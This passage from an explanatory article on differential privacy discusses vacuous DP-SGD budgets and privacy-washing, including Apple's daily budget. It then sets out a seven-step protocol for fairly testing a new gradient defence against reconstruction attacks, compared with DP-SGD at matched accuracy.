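Cyffers largely agrees with that limit. When the budget is very large, she recommends first checking whether the accounting is tight, then looking for a better algorithm, such as one with random sampling. If every option still has a large budget, developers can use DP-SGD without claiming full privacy. She also warns of privacy-washing, in which a company uses DP to make a weak or intrusive system look safe. Apple advertised a small ε for its first deployment but allowed a budget of 16 per day, which added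 up to a meaningless guarantee within days.

Her argument about the burden of proof is convincing, but it does not show that DP-SGD with a vacuous budget beats every heuristic. Settling that requires experiments, which the 2024 tests provide for five defences against membership inference. Gradient inversion needs a separate test.

### A test for a new gradient defence

A designer could run such a test in seven steps.

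1. Fix the rules before attacking. State whether the server sees single gradients or several local steps, how large the batches are, and what error counts as a reconstruction. If the defence is meant for any network, include one with a fully connected first layer.

2. Match test accuracy. Train the new defence and DP-SGD to the same accuracy on unseen data, for example one, three and five percentage points below the undefended model. Give both the same number of tuning runs. For DP-SGD, vary the clipping norm, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and keep the settings that allow the most noise at the target accuracy.

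3. Adapt the attack to each defence. The attacker should know the code but not the random draws. They should imitate any pruning, weight entries by their noise, search for hidden random values, and try leaving out each layer. Run the attack on a deliberately weakened version of the defence first, since an attack that fails even there probably has a fault.

4. Use strong priors. One attacker should have a modern image generator trained on similar data, and another should have a list of, say, 1,000 candidates that includes the true image. Repeat both attacks without the gradient, so that success due to the prior alone does not count as leakage.

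5. Plant vulnerable examples. These should include mislabelled pictures, very dark or otherwise unusual ones, and near-copies. Report the share of planted images recovered and the worst individual results as well as the mean. If an attack recovers none of 300 independently tested images, the true rate for that attack and that kind of image could still be 1%, at 95% confidence.

6. Attack every stage of training. Use updates from the untrained model, the early rounds and the final rounds, and let one attacker combine all rounds in which the target took part. Test a freshly initialised model late in training too if the server could send one.

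7. Publish the DP-SGD budget. Give ε, δ and ρ for all rounds together, with the clipping norm, the noise multiplier, the sampling method and the protected unit. State whether the budget holds against the server that receives the update. Then calculate the limit on reconstruction for a realistic κ, even if the answer is that there is no limit.

A new defence passes if, at every stage of training, the best attack recovers fewer planted images from it than from DP-SGD at the same accuracy. The designer should publish the code and the trained models, because the result lasts only until someone finds a better attack.
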